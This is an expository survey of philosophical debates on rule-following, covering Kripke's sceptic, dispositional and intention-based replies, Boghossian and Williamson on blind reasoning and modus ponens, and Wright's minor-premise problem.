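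Bringing in other people does not solve the problem. Wright proposed in 1980 that only a community's agreement gives sense to the idea of using a word correctly. But if one person can mistake a cow for a horse in the dark, Boghossian asks, what would stop 17,000 similar people from making the same mistake?

Simon Blackburn replied to the finitude problem in 1984 by pointing out that ordinary objects have infinitely many dispositions. A fragile glass would break if struck at different places and from different angles. It would even break if struck on Alpha Centauri, though nobody could get it there before it decayed. So perhaps Jones can have infinitely many dispositions too.

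In 1989 Boghossian thought that replies of this kind put the burden of proof on Kripke. Physicists accept the ideal gas laws without knowing everything else that would be true if there were ideal gases, so Jones may be able to say what she would do under ideal conditions without knowing all the details. Boghossian did see that some idealisations go too far, since nobody would say that a tortoise has the ability to overtake a hare because it would do so if it were much bigger and faster. But there was no general account of which idealisations were acceptable, and he thought Kripke had to show that this one was not.

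By 2012 Boghossian believed that he had underestimated the finitude problem. Someone could strike the glass at infinitely many places and angles simply because it is a physical object, so it needs no idealising. But nothing about human beings implies that they can grasp infinitely long propositions or add numbers of any length. In a 2015 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, he added that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and keep the same physical characteristics, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but it doesn't follow that she has the potential to become world champion. The case is very like that of the tortoise. Boghossian could now explain that the idealisation is wrong because it turns Jones into a different kind of being.

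This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that Jones has a single disposition covering every possible sum, but less clearly to someone who builds that disposition out of simpler ones. To add two long numbers on paper, a person needs only to add single digits and carry, and Jones can do each of those steps. In 2020, Jared Warren defended a view on which complex dispositions consist of simple ones in this way. He counts only the responses that a person would give in normal situations, when nothing such as drink or exhaustion is interfering with her thinking, and that she would give again if she checked.

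Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu, who revised the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry in November 2026, doubt that this solves the error problem. Someone who reliably gives the sum when she is clear-headed might mean addition and be answering correctly, or mean something like quaddition and be answering some questions wrongly. Warren has to describe normal situations in a way that excludes the second possibility, without mentioning what the speaker means. One could reply that her disposition makes it true that she means addition, so there is no second possibility to exclude. Miller and Sultanescu respond that Warren still has to give reason to think such a description is available. Their request is reasonable, but they have not proved that nobody could meet it.

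Boghossian's 1989 paper gives a more general argument against the dispositional theory. A sober, attentive man may mistake a currawong, an Australian bird, for a magpie because he believes that all the birds nearby are magpies, or because he trusts the Pope and believes that the Pope has called this one a magpie. To describe conditions in which he could not be mistaken, a theorist would have to exclude every set of background beliefs that might mislead him, without using the notions of belief or meaning. But anyone who could do that would already know, in non-mental terms, what it is to have a belief with a particular content, and would not need the dispositional theory.

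Kripke thought that dispositions were irrelevant in any case. Jones knows that she is disposed to say 125, since she has just said it, but this does not show that her answer was more than a "jack-in-the-box" response. Boghossian develops this objection using modus ponens. If Jones accepts this rule, her acceptance explains and rationalises both her drawing the conclusion and her being disposed to draw it. Since nothing can explain or rationalise itself, accepting the rule must be something other than having the disposition. Reiland points out that this counts against dispositional accounts of how people use words, but not against dispositional accounts of how mental states come to represent things, because a mental state can represent a table without guiding anybody.

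### The appeal to the community

Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact makes it true that Jones means addition. Kripke then offers, on Wittgenstein's behalf, a "sceptical solution" that accepts this conclusion and instead describes when people are entitled to say that she means addition, and why saying so is useful. They may say it when her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases, and it helps them to know, for example, which grocers they can rely on for five apples. John McDowell objected in 1984 that the paradox rests on a mistaken assumption about interpretation, which Kripke should have corrected instead of accepting the paradox. Boghossian found both responses unsatisfactory. Against Kripke, he argued that people who knew that drink had made their own arithmetic unreliable would not insist that Jones agree with them. They would ask whether she gave the sum,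 and that test involves no reference to a community. McDowell also held that meaning requires a communal practice, but he refused to say what correct use consists in, and Boghossian could not see what else would support the requirement.

### Intentions and irreducible content

Wright thought that Jones could answer the sceptic fairly simply, by saying that she intended to add. In papers collected in 2001, he argued that people ordinarily take intentions to have the very features that Kripke found puzzling. An intention can be general, and so cover indefinitely many cases the person has never thought about. Someone who intends to answer every email on receipt has an intention about emails that nobody has written yet, and that intention also makes sense of what she does when one arrives. Boghossian calls this the Intention View, on which accepting a rule is having a general intention to conform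 to it.

For Wright, the hard question was how people know their own intentions. Boghossian illustrates it with Doron, who can say with authority that he wants to play chess without running through all the rules. Yet if Doron turns out not to understand the rules, others will conclude that he did not want to play chess after all. It is strange that he can so easily know about a state that depends on what he would do later. Wright suggested that a person's best judgement about what she intends helps to determine what she intends, rather than detecting an independent fact. Boghossian objected that the judgement must already have content, so judgements cannot give all mental states their content.

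The Intention View also seems to fit some rules better than others. People follow moral rules, for example, but can't easily tell whether they are following Kant's principles, judging by consequences, or muddling the two. If they had adopted these rules by forming intentions, one would expect them to know. A defender could say that the intentions are tacit, and Boghossian thinks this reply is undeveloped but not hopeless.

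Kripke would ask what makes Jones's intention an intention to add and not to quadd. Boghossian answered in 1989 that the contents of thoughts may be irreducible. Perhaps nothing more basic makes the intention one to add, and what it is for a thought to be about addition can't be stated in physical or dispositional terms. Kripke had considered a similar idea about meaning and called it "desperate", because it left the primitive state mysterious and because he did not see how a finite mind could contain a state that settled infinitely many cases. Boghossian replied that Kripke had merely expressed puzzlement. To rule the idea out, Kripke would have needed to argue that only natural properties are real or that irreducible content is inherently flawed, and he did neither.

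Boghossian thought that words may well get their meanings from people's beliefs and intentions in some complicated way that philosophers can explain, and he did not posit a primitive state for each word of English. He also admitted that irreducible content creates a serious problem about causation. When Neil reaches for his glass because he believes there is wine in it, the content of his belief helps to cause his arm to move, but it is hard to see how if physics can fully explain the movement.

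Some philosophers now defend a stronger view. Boghossian argued in 2015 that if meanings are determinate, the finitude problem shows that the non-semantic facts do not settle them. Two people could then be alike in every physical respect and mean different things. Anandi Hattiangadi argued for a similar conclusion in 2024. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can regard content as irreducible without accepting this conclusion. Others still hope to find something outside the speaker's mind that favours addition. David Lewis proposed in 1983 that adding is a more natural thing to intend than quadding, since quadding requires doing something different once the numbers get big. James Shaw has recently defended a version of this that relies only on everyday ideas of regularity. Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness applies both to physical properties and to mathematical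 functions.

### Does meaning come from following rules?

Kripke had reason not to accept the Intention View, because he assumed that an expression gets its meaning from people following rules for its use. Boghossian reads him as applying this to thought as well as speech. Many philosophers hold that people think in a "language of thought", a system of mental symbols. If those symbols also get their meaning from rules, the Intention View is circular. To follow a rule, Jones must have an intention, which requires mental symbols that mean something. For those symbols to mean something, she must follow rules for using them, which requires further intentions.

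Boghossian had already rejected the assumption about mental symbols in 1989. Following a rule, as people ordinarily understand it, means intentionally trying to do what the rule says. Someone who does this already has mental states with content, so following rules can't be the source of all content. In 2012 he named the assumption and added a simpler objection. Jones has no access to her mental symbols and, for all she knows, may not have any, so it makes little sense to say that she, rather than some mechanism in her brain, follows rules for using them.

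Boghossian was less sure about public words. "Tiger" obviously applies correctly only to tigers, but it doesn't follow that the word got its meaning because speakers committed themselves to applying it only to tigers. Still, when someone calls a newly encountered animal a tiger, her understanding of the word seems to guide her. Boghossian defended Kripke's assumption about public words in a 2006 seminar, retreated from it in a draft, and finally decided there was a strong case for it. This leaves the Intention View tenable, because the intentions behind Jones's use of "+" can have contents that don't depend on her following any rules.

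### Which rule, and what it requires here

In a 1989 paper on Noam Chomsky's linguistics, Wright distinguished two questions. Kripke's sceptic asks the first, "How can I tell which rule I (used to) follow?" The second is how someone can tell what a rule she already grasps requires of her in the present case. Wright later complained that the usual label for the subject, "the Rule-following Considerations", encourages people to conflate distinct issues.

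Suppose that Jones has an answer to the first question. She intends to add, the content of her intention is irreducible, and the sceptic accepts this. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57. Her intention covers all pairs of numbers but does not single out this pair. It requires her to give the sum, so 125 is the correct answer. But this does not yet explain how she gets from the intention to that answer.

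The same is true of a chess player who unquestionably follows the normal rule for castling. She comes back from a break and has to decide whether she may castle now. In a passage from his Chomsky paper that Boghossian quotes, Wright says that applying a rule correctly typically takes a "double success". The player must take in the position and the earlier course of the game, and she must know whether the rule lets her castle given these facts. She could fail at either even if there were no doubt about which rule she was following.

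Wright grants that the rule may be completely definite, even an eternal object of the kind Plato believed in. The follower must still apply it to the case in front of her, and if she does so by following a further rule, the same question arises about that rule. He therefore connects Wittgenstein's regress of interpretations with the second question, whereas Kripke had connected it with the first. He concedes that Wittgenstein's wording makes this hard to see, because talk of interpreting a rule suggests that its meaning is still unsettled.

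Boghossian finds a clearer sign of the second question in §219 of the *Investigations*, where Wittgenstein doubts that it would help if a rule had already fixed every step. His doubt is baffling on Kripke's reading, since a rule with a fixed meaning is what the sceptic said nobody could have. It makes sense if Wittgenstein wanted to know how even such a rule could lead somebody to write 1002.

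## 2000 to 2020: Whether inferring without a justification can give knowledge

People who reason by modus ponens can cite their premises, but most could not say why those premises entitle them to the conclusion. Wittgenstein's teacher similarly runs out of reasons when asked why writing 1002 after 1000 counts as adding two. Around 2000, Boghossian began to ask whether people can gain knowledge by reasoning even when they cannot give such a justification. He assumed that they do make inferences, and only later asked how it is possible to follow a rule of inference at all.

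In *Blind Reasoning* (2003), Boghossian and Williamson debated Boghossian's answer to the question of what allows an inference to pass justification from its premises to its conclusion. In Boghossian's example, he sees from a schedule that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall today, and he sees from his calendar that it is the 20th. He concludes that she is playing there today. The schedule and the calendar justify his premises, and his conclusion seems to inherit their justification. Without it, he would hardly know who was playing.

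In an earlier paper, *Knowledge of Logic*, Boghossian (2001) distinguished being disposed to reason by modus ponens from believing that modus ponens is valid, meaning that it never leads from truths to a falsehood. A child can have the disposition without the belief. So we can ask separately whether a person who reasons by modus ponens knows that Argerich is playing and whether she knows that modus ponens is valid, and the answers may differ.

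### Reliability and the clairvoyant

On the simplest view, a valid inference is enough, provided the reasoner has independent justification for her premises. Boghossian calls this view simple inferential externalism, because the reasoner may be entirely unaware of the fact that makes the inference good.

Fermat's last theorem supplies a counterexample to the view that an inference passes on justification just by being valid. Suppose someone learns that x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and that n is greater than 2, and immediately infers that xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. Andrew Wiles proved that this inference never goes wrong. But someone who had never heard of the proof and had not checked the numbers would have no justification for the conclusion. One could reply that only simple valid inferences pass on justification. Boghossian answers that "simple" must then mean that people can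 easily see that the inference is valid, so the justification depends on their seeing this and not on validity alone.

He also uses a case from the philosopher Laurence BonJour. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. Boghossian thinks Norman's belief is unjustified, because Norman is irresponsible to trust a belief that, as far as he can tell, came from nowhere.

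An ordinary reasoner may have no more to say in defence of modus ponens than Norman has in defence of his clairvoyance. If she is justified and he is not, something else must distinguish them.

### Why a prior justification is circular

Perhaps she can tell, just by thinking about it, that her premises give her good reason to believe her conclusion. Boghossian calls the view that she must be able to do this simple inferential internalism. He argues that nobody could meet the requirement, even with a special power of seeing which rules are valid:

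1. To be justified in concluding that Argerich is playing, he must be able to know that his inference is valid.
2. Suppose he sees that every inference by modus ponens is valid.
3. To apply this to the concert, he has to reason that his inference is an inference by modus ponens and is therefore valid.
4. That reasoning itself uses modus ponens, so he must already be able to use the rule with justification.

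This is related to Carroll's regress. Even if he saw directly that the concert inference is valid, he would still have to get from "this inference is valid, and I am justified in believing its premises" to "I am justified in believing its conclusion", and Boghossian holds that this step is another inference.

Wright had suggested, in defence of the internalist, that seeing that a conclusion follows might justify a person in accepting it directly, just as seeing the sky justifies her in believing that it is blue. Boghossian replies that the gap between what she sees and what she comes to believe is too wide. Someone who points to dark clouds when asked how she knows it will rain is leaving an inference unstated, and he thinks a person who accepts a conclusion because she sees that it follows is doing the same. He admits that he has only a rough test for when a gap is too wide, so this part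 of his argument is less secure than the four steps above.

The internalist requirement is also too demanding. In *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, Wright (2023) mentions young children and a dog that the Stoic Chrysippus is supposed to have described. The dog loses its quarry at a junction, sniffs every road but one, finds no scent, and runs down the last without sniffing. If the dog can learn something in this way, it does so without any notion of a good reason.

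Boghossian thinks that the claim that nobody is justified in reasoning by modus ponens undermines itself, since one would have reached it by deductive reasoning. He concludes that some inferences must be "blind but justifying", taking "blind" from Wittgenstein's remark about obeying a rule blindly.

### Inferences that a concept requires

Boghossian's explanation starts from the idea that a person has the concept expressed by "if" only if she is willing to reason by modus ponens. Someone who accepted "if it is the 20th, Argerich is playing" and "it is the 20th", but saw no connection between them and Argerich's playing, would not seem to understand "if". If so, nobody could have collected evidence that modus ponens was a good rule before starting to use it, because having any thought containing "if" requires already being willing to use the rule. Boghossian infers that nobody can be at fault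 for using it without such evidence. Norman, by contrast, could think about where the President is without trusting his clairvoyance.

On this account, someone who cannot defend modus ponens is entitled to use it because she understands "if". She doesn't need to know that her understanding entitles her.

The account needs some restriction, because people can invent concepts that require bad inferences. The logician Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk" in 1960 and gave it two rules. From any sentence A, one may infer "A tonk B", whatever B is. From "A tonk B", one may infer B. The first rule resembles a rule for "or", and the second resembles a rule for "and". Each would be harmless by itself, but together they give derivations like this one:

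1. Today is the 20th. (Premise)
2. Today is the 20th tonk Argerich is playing on the Moon. (From 1, by the first rule)
3. Argerich is playing on the Moon. (From 2, by the second rule)

Any other sentence could replace the one about the Moon, so anyone who accepted both rules could derive every sentence, including contradictions, from a single premise. If a person were entitled to every inference that a concept required, inventing "tonk" would entitle her to believe anything.

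Boghossian thinks nobody could have the concept of tonk, since a person prepared to infer anything from anything would no longer have recognisable beliefs. He thinks racists do have the concept expressed by "boche", though, an old term of abuse for Germans. A speaker who uses the word is willing to infer from someone's being German that he is boche, and from his being boche that he is cruel. But having the concept doesn't entitle anyone to believe that Germans are cruel.

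It is not enough to require that the inferences never lead from truth to falsehood. Boghossian imagines a theorist who introduces the word "aqua" with the rules that whatever is water is aqua, and whatever is aqua is H₂O. These rules may well meet that requirement, but nobody could learn the composition of water by inventing a word. Schechter and Enoch (2006) remark in *Meaning and Justification* that science would be much easier if people could.

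Boghossian's diagnosis is that "aqua" is defective because nobody can have the concept without believing a theory about the world. Physicists do better with "neutrino". One can divide the theory of neutrinos into two claims:

- Something exists that behaves as the theory describes.
- If something behaves in that way, it is a neutrino.

A person needs to accept only the second claim to have the concept, so she can still wonder whether neutrinos exist. Boghossian holds that people should use a conditional version of a concept, like this one, whenever one is available. But they can't do this for "if" itself, because they would need "if" to state the condition. They therefore have no more cautious concept to use, and they can't be irresponsible for reasoning by modus ponens without one. He concludes that people are entitled to the inferences that a non-defective concept requires.

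This restriction deals with the examples, but it seems to establish less than Boghossian needed. Wright points out that showing an inference is not irresponsible doesn't show that it passes on the evidence for its premises. A prisoner whose guards have always lied to him about the weather may be blameless for believing them, but he knows nothing about the weather. Boghossian said that he was concerned only with blamelessness, and left open whether the inference also had to be valid. Wright also wonders whether a dog has the concept of disjunction, and why people who know that some concepts are defective shouldn't have to check their own. Schechter and Enoch argue instead that even if an account based on meaning sorted every rule correctly, it could not be the fundamental explanation of why people are justified in using modus ponens.

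### Speakers who reject modus ponens

In his half of *Blind Reasoning*, Williamson attacked the premise that understanding "if" requires willingness to reason by modus ponens. He argued that speakers with unorthodox views can reject an inference and still understand the words in it. Smokrovic recounts that one of Williamson's cases is the logician Vann McGee, who in 1985 published what he took to be counterexamples to modus ponens.

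The best known example concerns the American presidential election of 1980. Polls put Ronald Reagan, a Republican, well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. It was reasonable to believe that a Republican would win. It was also reasonable to believe that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. Modus ponens then gives the conclusion that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. But someone who had seen the polls would expect Carter to win if Reagan didn't.

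McGee plainly understands "if", whether or not he was right about modus ponens. Williamson concludes that a thinker can consider the inference and decline to make it, so she can't excuse making it on the ground that her concept left her no choice.

McGee's example is less damaging than it looks, because he objects only to certain instances of the rule whose conclusion is itself a conditional. He would have accepted the inference about the concert. Boghossian could therefore say that understanding "if" requires accepting the rule in simple cases. Rattan and Wikforss, in *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?*, likewise argue that Williamson's arguments work only against the most demanding views of what understanding involves.

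Wright chaired the 2003 session but gave up his own comments because the two speakers ran long. He published some of them twenty years later. He thinks both men were wrong to assume that someone who grasps a concept must be disposed to use it as the concept requires. A person can know how others use "boche" and refuse to join in. But speakers are expected to use words in accordance with the concepts they express unless they have a reason not to. Wright argues that this is enough to make ordinary users of modus ponens blameless. They would need an argument only for dropping out of the practice, as McGee did.

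Boghossian was still defending blind reasoning in *Inferentialism and the Epistemology of Logic* (2012). He and Williamson continued the dispute in their joint book, *Debating the A Priori* (2020), mostly with examples about "and". In Boghossian (2020), *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, an expert, Vanna, comes to doubt for theoretical reasons that "Mary ate the apple" follows from "Mary ate the apple and the pear". Boghossian agrees that she still understands "and", provided that she finds the inference compelling when she considers it by itself. Williamson thinks she could stop finding it compelling and still understand "and". His last reply, *Boghossian on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori Once Again* (2020), compares this with learning mathematics, where a beginner gradually stops being tempted by a mistake.

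Boghossian doubts that Vanna would still have the same concept if she saw no plausibility at all in the inference. He compares her with a child who has never accepted such an inference and gives no reason for refusing. Nobody would say that this child had learned "and", just as nobody would say that Wittgenstein's pupil understood "+2" if he failed even in simple cases. This is convincing about the child but less convincing about Vanna, who has used the word correctly for decades and can still predict what everyone else will infer.

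Paolo Casalegno described a different sort of speaker, Mary, whose disability prevents her from making any inferences. She can still look at a scene and correctly say that the box is red and the book is blue, so she seems to know what "and" means. Boghossian answers that she still has a skill with the word, and that there may be more than one way to master a concept. If so, someone could understand "and" without being able to make, let alone defend, the inferences that Boghossian had treated as essential to understanding it.

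### Boghossian's change of mind

By this time Boghossian had a different reason to be dissatisfied with his account. In a postscript to his 1997 chapter on analyticity, written some twenty years after the chapter, he says he turned decisively against the account because a thinker can't tell by introspection which of her dispositions her concepts require. If her entitlement comes from such a disposition, it is as hidden from her as the reliability of Norman's power is from Norman. Boghossian adds that if he could accept justification that is hidden from the thinker, he would simply appeal to reliability.

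He had also come to think that understanding could not explain all the knowledge people have without relying on observation. For example, people know that nothing can be red and green all over. But a person could have the concept of red without having the concept of green, so the concept of red can't contain the information that red excludes green.

In *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, Boghossian (2020) adds intuition to his account and calls this a substantial change of mind. In 2001 he had dismissed intuition as "a name for the mystery we are addressing". He still allows that some knowledge comes from understanding alone, but he thinks that in other cases something just strikes a person as true. His example is Edmund Gettier's story of Smith, who has good evidence for a belief that turns out to be true only by coincidence. Most people judge that Smith's belief isn't knowledge.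 Boghossian thinks that they can't say which features of the case make this so, but that their judgment is still justified.

Wright denies that this is how people judge such cases. If someone says that Smith doesn't know, we can sensibly ask why, and she can answer that Smith was right only by coincidence. In any case, an intuition that modus ponens is valid would not break the circle that Boghossian described in 2003, because a reasoner would still have to apply that intuition to the inference she is making.

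### Knowing and being able to claim to know

Perhaps a reasoner could use modus ponens to prove that modus ponens is valid. Wright examines this idea, which Boghossian had once supported, with a short proof. Apart from modus ponens, it uses only the rule that if one can derive B by assuming A, one may conclude "if A, then B" and drop the assumption:

1. P. (Assumption)
2. If P, then Q. (Assumption)
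3. Q. (From 1 and 2, by modus ponens)
4. If (if P, then Q), then Q. (From 2 and 3, dropping the second assumption)
5. If P, then if (if P, then Q), then Q. (From 1 and 4, dropping the first assumption)

Line 5 states what modus ponens permits and no longer depends on any assumption, but line 3 used the rule. *Knowledge of Validity* explains that philosophers who favour such proofs offer them to people who already use modus ponens and want to be justified in believing that it is valid, not to sceptics who refuse to reason by it.

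One can prove the rules for "tonk" in the same way. Wright doesn't think this settles the matter, since modus ponens is valid and the rules for "tonk" are not, and a sound method may give knowledge even if an unsound one resembles it. But he objects that a person who gave the proof blindly could not claim to know its conclusion, because to claim it she would have to vouch for her reasoning, and so for modus ponens. More fundamentally, he doubts that anyone could give the proof blindly, and he thinks this objection, if sound, is fatal to the idea. Line 5 is meant to hold for every P and Q, and to accept it on that understanding, the person giving the proof must consider whether each step would be good whatever P and Q were.

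In *Reconsidering the Epistemology of Deductive-Inferential Validity*, Demont (2008) takes the point about claims further. In his example, he is planning a hike in the Alps. He believes that if alpine choughs gather in large groups, the weather will change within two days, and he sees that they have gathered. He argues that being justified in drawing the conclusion is "worthless" unless he can also be justified in claiming that the inference is valid, because whether he is blameworthy depends on what other people will accept.

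"Worthless" is too strong, since a hiker who correctly infers that the weather will change can pack a raincoat even if he has never heard of validity. But Demont is right that the hiker will have trouble if a companion disputes the inference, and people often reason to convince somebody else. Demont proposes that an inference passes on justification only if the people involved accept both its premises and its conclusion as common ground. He presents this as a sketch. Taken literally, it would mean that nobody could learn something by inference before the others had accepted it.

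Wright responds by giving up the claim to know that modus ponens is valid. He suggests that people have an unearned entitlement to believe it, because they can't avoid relying on it when they reflect on anything, they have no reason to doubt it, and no inquiry could satisfactorily confirm it. In a 2004 paper he called this attitude "rational trust". Norman could not claim the same entitlement for his clairvoyance, because he could easily do without it and could test it against the newspapers.

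For Wright, a child can know by inference that Argerich is playing without knowing that modus ponens is valid. A logician can state the rule and describe what would follow if it failed, but she too relies on it without having established it, so she may be no better off than the child in that respect.

### Rules that people cannot do without

In *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?* (2008), Enoch and Schechter try to justify the use of modus ponens by what people need it for. They borrow a parable from Hans Reichenbach in which a blind man, lost in the mountains, finds a path with his stick. He doesn't know whether it leads to safety or over a precipice, but he follows it because if anything will get him out, the path will.

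They hold that some projects, such as planning what to do if various things happen, are rationally required, meaning that a person who didn't engage in them would be failing as a rational being. A person is justified in using a basic method, one that doesn't rest on any other, if she can succeed in such a project by using it and could not succeed if the method was ineffective. Making a plan of the form "if it rains, take the train" requires the concept of a conditional, and carrying it out requires using modus ponens to infer from the rain that she should take the train. If modus ponens didn't work, planning of this kind would be hopeless. The fallacious reverse inference, from her taking the train to the conclusion that it is raining, isn't needed for any such project.

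The obvious objection is that this shows that modus ponens is useful, not that it is likely to lead to the truth. The blind man has good reason to follow the path, but no reason to believe that it will take him home. Enoch and Schechter reply that the question is whether a thinker is being responsible, and that she is not irresponsible if she has no other way of doing something she must do. Their conclusion is therefore open to Wright's complaint about Boghossian, since a responsible thinker may still lack evidence. Kelley has since proposed a less pragmatic version, which counts only methods that are indispensable for projects essential to inquiry.

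On Enoch and Schechter's account, a person who reasons by modus ponens doesn't need any view about whether it is indispensable. They don't extend this to methods that rest on other methods. Someone who relies on a thermometer needs some justification for thinking that it works. Most rules that people learn from one another are more like the thermometer. A nurse who has been taught to infer a fever from the colour of a strip on a patient's forehead could manage without the strip, and could ask whether it is accurate. She doesn't have to know how it works, but she needs some reason to trust it, even if that is only the word of a colleague who has used it for years.

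## 2002 to 2012: Wright's minor-premise problem

A nurse who infers a fever from the colour of a strip must first see its colour. She can cite the colour as her reason for thinking that the patient has a fever, but she has little to cite for her judgement of the colour itself. Conversations with Boghossian about Lewis Carroll brought Wright back to such cases after more than a decade away from the topic, and he gave a paper on them at New York University in 2002. *Rule-Following without Reasons* developed from that paper. Wright named the difficulty the minor-premise problem in his 2012 replies.

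### The modus ponens model

Wright starts with castling, the chess move in which the king moves two squares towards a rook and the rook jumps over it. A player who wonders whether she may castle can reason roughly like this:

- **Rule:** If neither the king nor the rook has moved in this game, the squares between them are empty, and no opposing piece attacks the king or any of those squares, then one may castle.
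- **Minor premise:** In this game neither my king nor this rook has moved, the squares between them are empty, and no opposing piece attacks the king or any of those squares.
- **Conclusion:** I may castle now.

The "if" clause of the rule states its trigger condition, and the minor premise adds that the condition holds in this game. On what Wright calls the modus ponens model, people follow rules by reasoning in this way. He thinks the model fits every case in which someone works out what a rule requires and can then give reasons by citing how they worked it out. If an opponent objects to the move, the player can point to the facts in the minor premise, which are her application reason. She need not have gone through the three lines consciously. Boghossian describes the email rule in much the same way, and requires only that the follower think, however fleetingly, that the rule's condition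 holds.

The rule for castling is hard to state correctly. Wright's wording would forbid castling on the queen's side whenever an opposing piece attacked the square next to the rook, which the real rule allows. In 2012 Wright added that the king and rook must be on the same rank, and left the reader to work out why. Without this condition, a player could promote a pawn to a rook at the far end of the king's own file and claim the right to castle with it, since the new rook has never moved. Many people castle legally without being able to state the rule this exactly, so the first line of the reasoning may describe a rule that a player accepts but could not write down.

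### Mistakes and misunderstandings

Suppose the player castles although her king has already moved. She may not know the rule, or she may know it but have forgotten that she moved the king out and back earlier in the game. An observer can always explain a wrong move by supposing that the player accepted a false minor premise. Wright compares this with explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. A man who walks out into the rain without an umbrella may not mind getting wet, or he may mind but not know that it is raining. Any behaviour is compatible with any desire if we attribute strange enough beliefs to the person.

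So no mistake proves by itself that someone has misunderstood a rule, though mistakes can be good evidence of it. If the player castles illegally in every game, and does it again after her opponent has reminded her where the king has been, a memory lapse becomes a far-fetched explanation.

For the same reason, understanding a rule never guarantees a correct move. Wright calls rule-following "pure" if grasping the rule would be enough to ensure that one applied it correctly, and he argues that there are no such cases. Someone who continues a series in her head doesn't need eyesight, as a chess player does, but she has to remember which number she has reached. It is hard to think of a rule that one could apply without perceiving anything, remembering anything or carrying out a process long enough to lose track of, as a pure case would require. Even someone whose only rule is to answer "yes"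 to every question has to notice when she is asked one.

With castling, we can separate the player's knowledge of the rule from her knowledge of the game. The first line gives the rule and the second gives the facts about the game, which someone who had never heard of castling could check. Wright noticed in 1989 that this separation is not always possible, because a person may have no concepts for describing her situation except the ones whose rules she is trying to follow. He set those cases aside to work on the easier ones, and returned to them in 2007.

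### The word "red"

Suppose that an English speaker who calls a tomato red is following a rule for the word. On the modus ponens model, she reasons as follows:

- **Rule:** If x is …, it is correct to call x "red".
- **Minor premise:** This tomato is …
- **Conclusion:** It is correct to call this tomato "red".

According to Wright, the missing word can hardly be anything other than "red". A description of the light that the tomato reflects would not fit, because a three-year-old can call the tomato red without making any judgement about light. With "red" in the gap, the rule is true and the inference is valid. But the speaker must then judge that the tomato is red before she can apply the rule, so she needs the concept of red before she can follow the rule for the word. She would be like Augustine's child, who could think before he could speak. Wright takes from Wittgenstein the opposite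 view, that for a great many concepts, having the concept consists in being able to use the word competently. If so, nobody could rely on a prior concept of red to apply the word, and the model fails for "red".

In 2012 Wright made the same point with the rule "If in pain, then assent to 'I am in pain'." Only someone who could already recognise her sensation as pain could apply it. To call a sensation "pain" is to classify it, and a classification can be right or wrong, so Wright thinks that questions about rules arise for sensations just as they do for tomatoes. He thinks this even though a person's sensations are directly present to her, which is why people tend to assume that recognising them is easy.

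The learner might remember the fire engine that her father called red and judge that the tomato is the same colour, but she would then need the concept of two things being the same colour, and she would have to apply it to a fire engine she can no longer see. Wright considers a simpler reply, and a natural one, that her reason for calling the tomato red is the way it looks. But the look seems to give her a reason because things that look that way are properly called red and this tomato looks that way. She is then reasoning by modus ponens again, with a concept of the look in place of the concept of red. She could apply that concept only if she recognised the look when she saw it again, which is most of what a child has to learn in learning "red".

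### Blindness and competence

Wright uses this argument to explain what Wittgenstein meant by obeying a rule blindly. On Wright's reading, someone follows a rule blindly if she has no prior judgement that gives her a reason for what she does, as a blind man moves through a strange place without first seeing what is ahead. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the blind man hesitates and the person who calls a tomato red does not. He does not think Wittgenstein was describing the speed or feel of such judgements, since a sighted person who walks into a room makes many judgements at once about what is in it, and nobody would call them blind. Someone who peers at a faded book cover for a minute before calling it red may well be following a rule blindly in Wright's sense, while a grandmaster who castles in half a second is not, because she could cite the position as her reason.

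In these basic cases, then, the follower has no application reason and could not have one. We can still say that a child knows the rule for "red", but Wright warns against understanding this as we would for castling. A chess player can castle legally because she knows the rule and consults it in deciding what to do. No such knowledge underlies the child's ability to call the right things red. In Wright's words, "The knowledge is the competence." He therefore denies that anything really guides the follower in such cases.

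Castling depends on basic cases too. To accept her minor premise, the player has to recognise a king and see that a square is empty. She may be able to use further concepts to give reasons for some of these judgements, but not for all of them. Wright concludes that all rule-following involves some basic rule-following.

Wright does not conclude that basic judgements are irrational. Only a rational creature could make them, they can be correct or responsibly made, and they can serve as reasons for other judgements, as the nurse's judgement about the strip's colour does. But he concedes that these points concern who can make a basic judgement and what follows from it, so they do not show that the judgement itself rests on a reason.

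Saharrea (2014), in *Seguir una regla*, accepts Wright's distinction between basic and other cases but denies that the basic ones are knowledge. On this view, calling something red is a commitment that people take on when they join a linguistic community. The commitment is neither true nor false, but it makes it possible for other judgements to be true or false. Saharrea compares it with Wittgenstein's late remarks on the philosopher G. E. Moore, who tried to prove that there is an external world by holding up his hands. If somebody looked at his own hand in ordinary circumstances and doubted that it was a hand, people would think he had left the community, rather than that he was a philosopher looking for an argument.

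This account may fit a teacher who points to a colour chart and says "this is red", but it fits ordinary remarks about tomatoes poorly. A person who sees a green tomato under a coloured lamp may call it red, and when she takes it outside she will say she was wrong. She could hardly have been wrong if what she said was neither true nor false. This case is no difficulty for Wright, who thinks basic judgements can be assessed as true and justified.

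### Wittgenstein's quietism

Philosophers call someone a quietist about a question if he declines to answer it with a theory and tries to show that it needs no answer. Wright wanted to know whether Wittgenstein had any good ground for being a quietist about what makes it the case that a rule requires one thing and not another. There seem to be only two possible answers:

- According to platonism, the rule and the circumstances settle what the rule requires, whatever anyone thinks about it. But people create rules by giving explanations and examples, and it is hard to see how they could thereby settle an unlimited number of cases that they have never considered, or how they could find out what they had settled.
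- According to communitarianism, a rule requires whatever the community agrees that it requires. But then a whole community could never misapply one of its own rules.

Wittgenstein rejects both. On his view, agreement in judgements makes rules possible but does not decide who is right in a particular case, and he does not say what does. In §654 of the *Investigations* he suggests that philosophers should stop looking for an explanation and say that "this language-game is played". In 1989 Wright was not satisfied with this and looked for a third answer, on which what at least some rules require depends on the judgements that competent people would make in good conditions.

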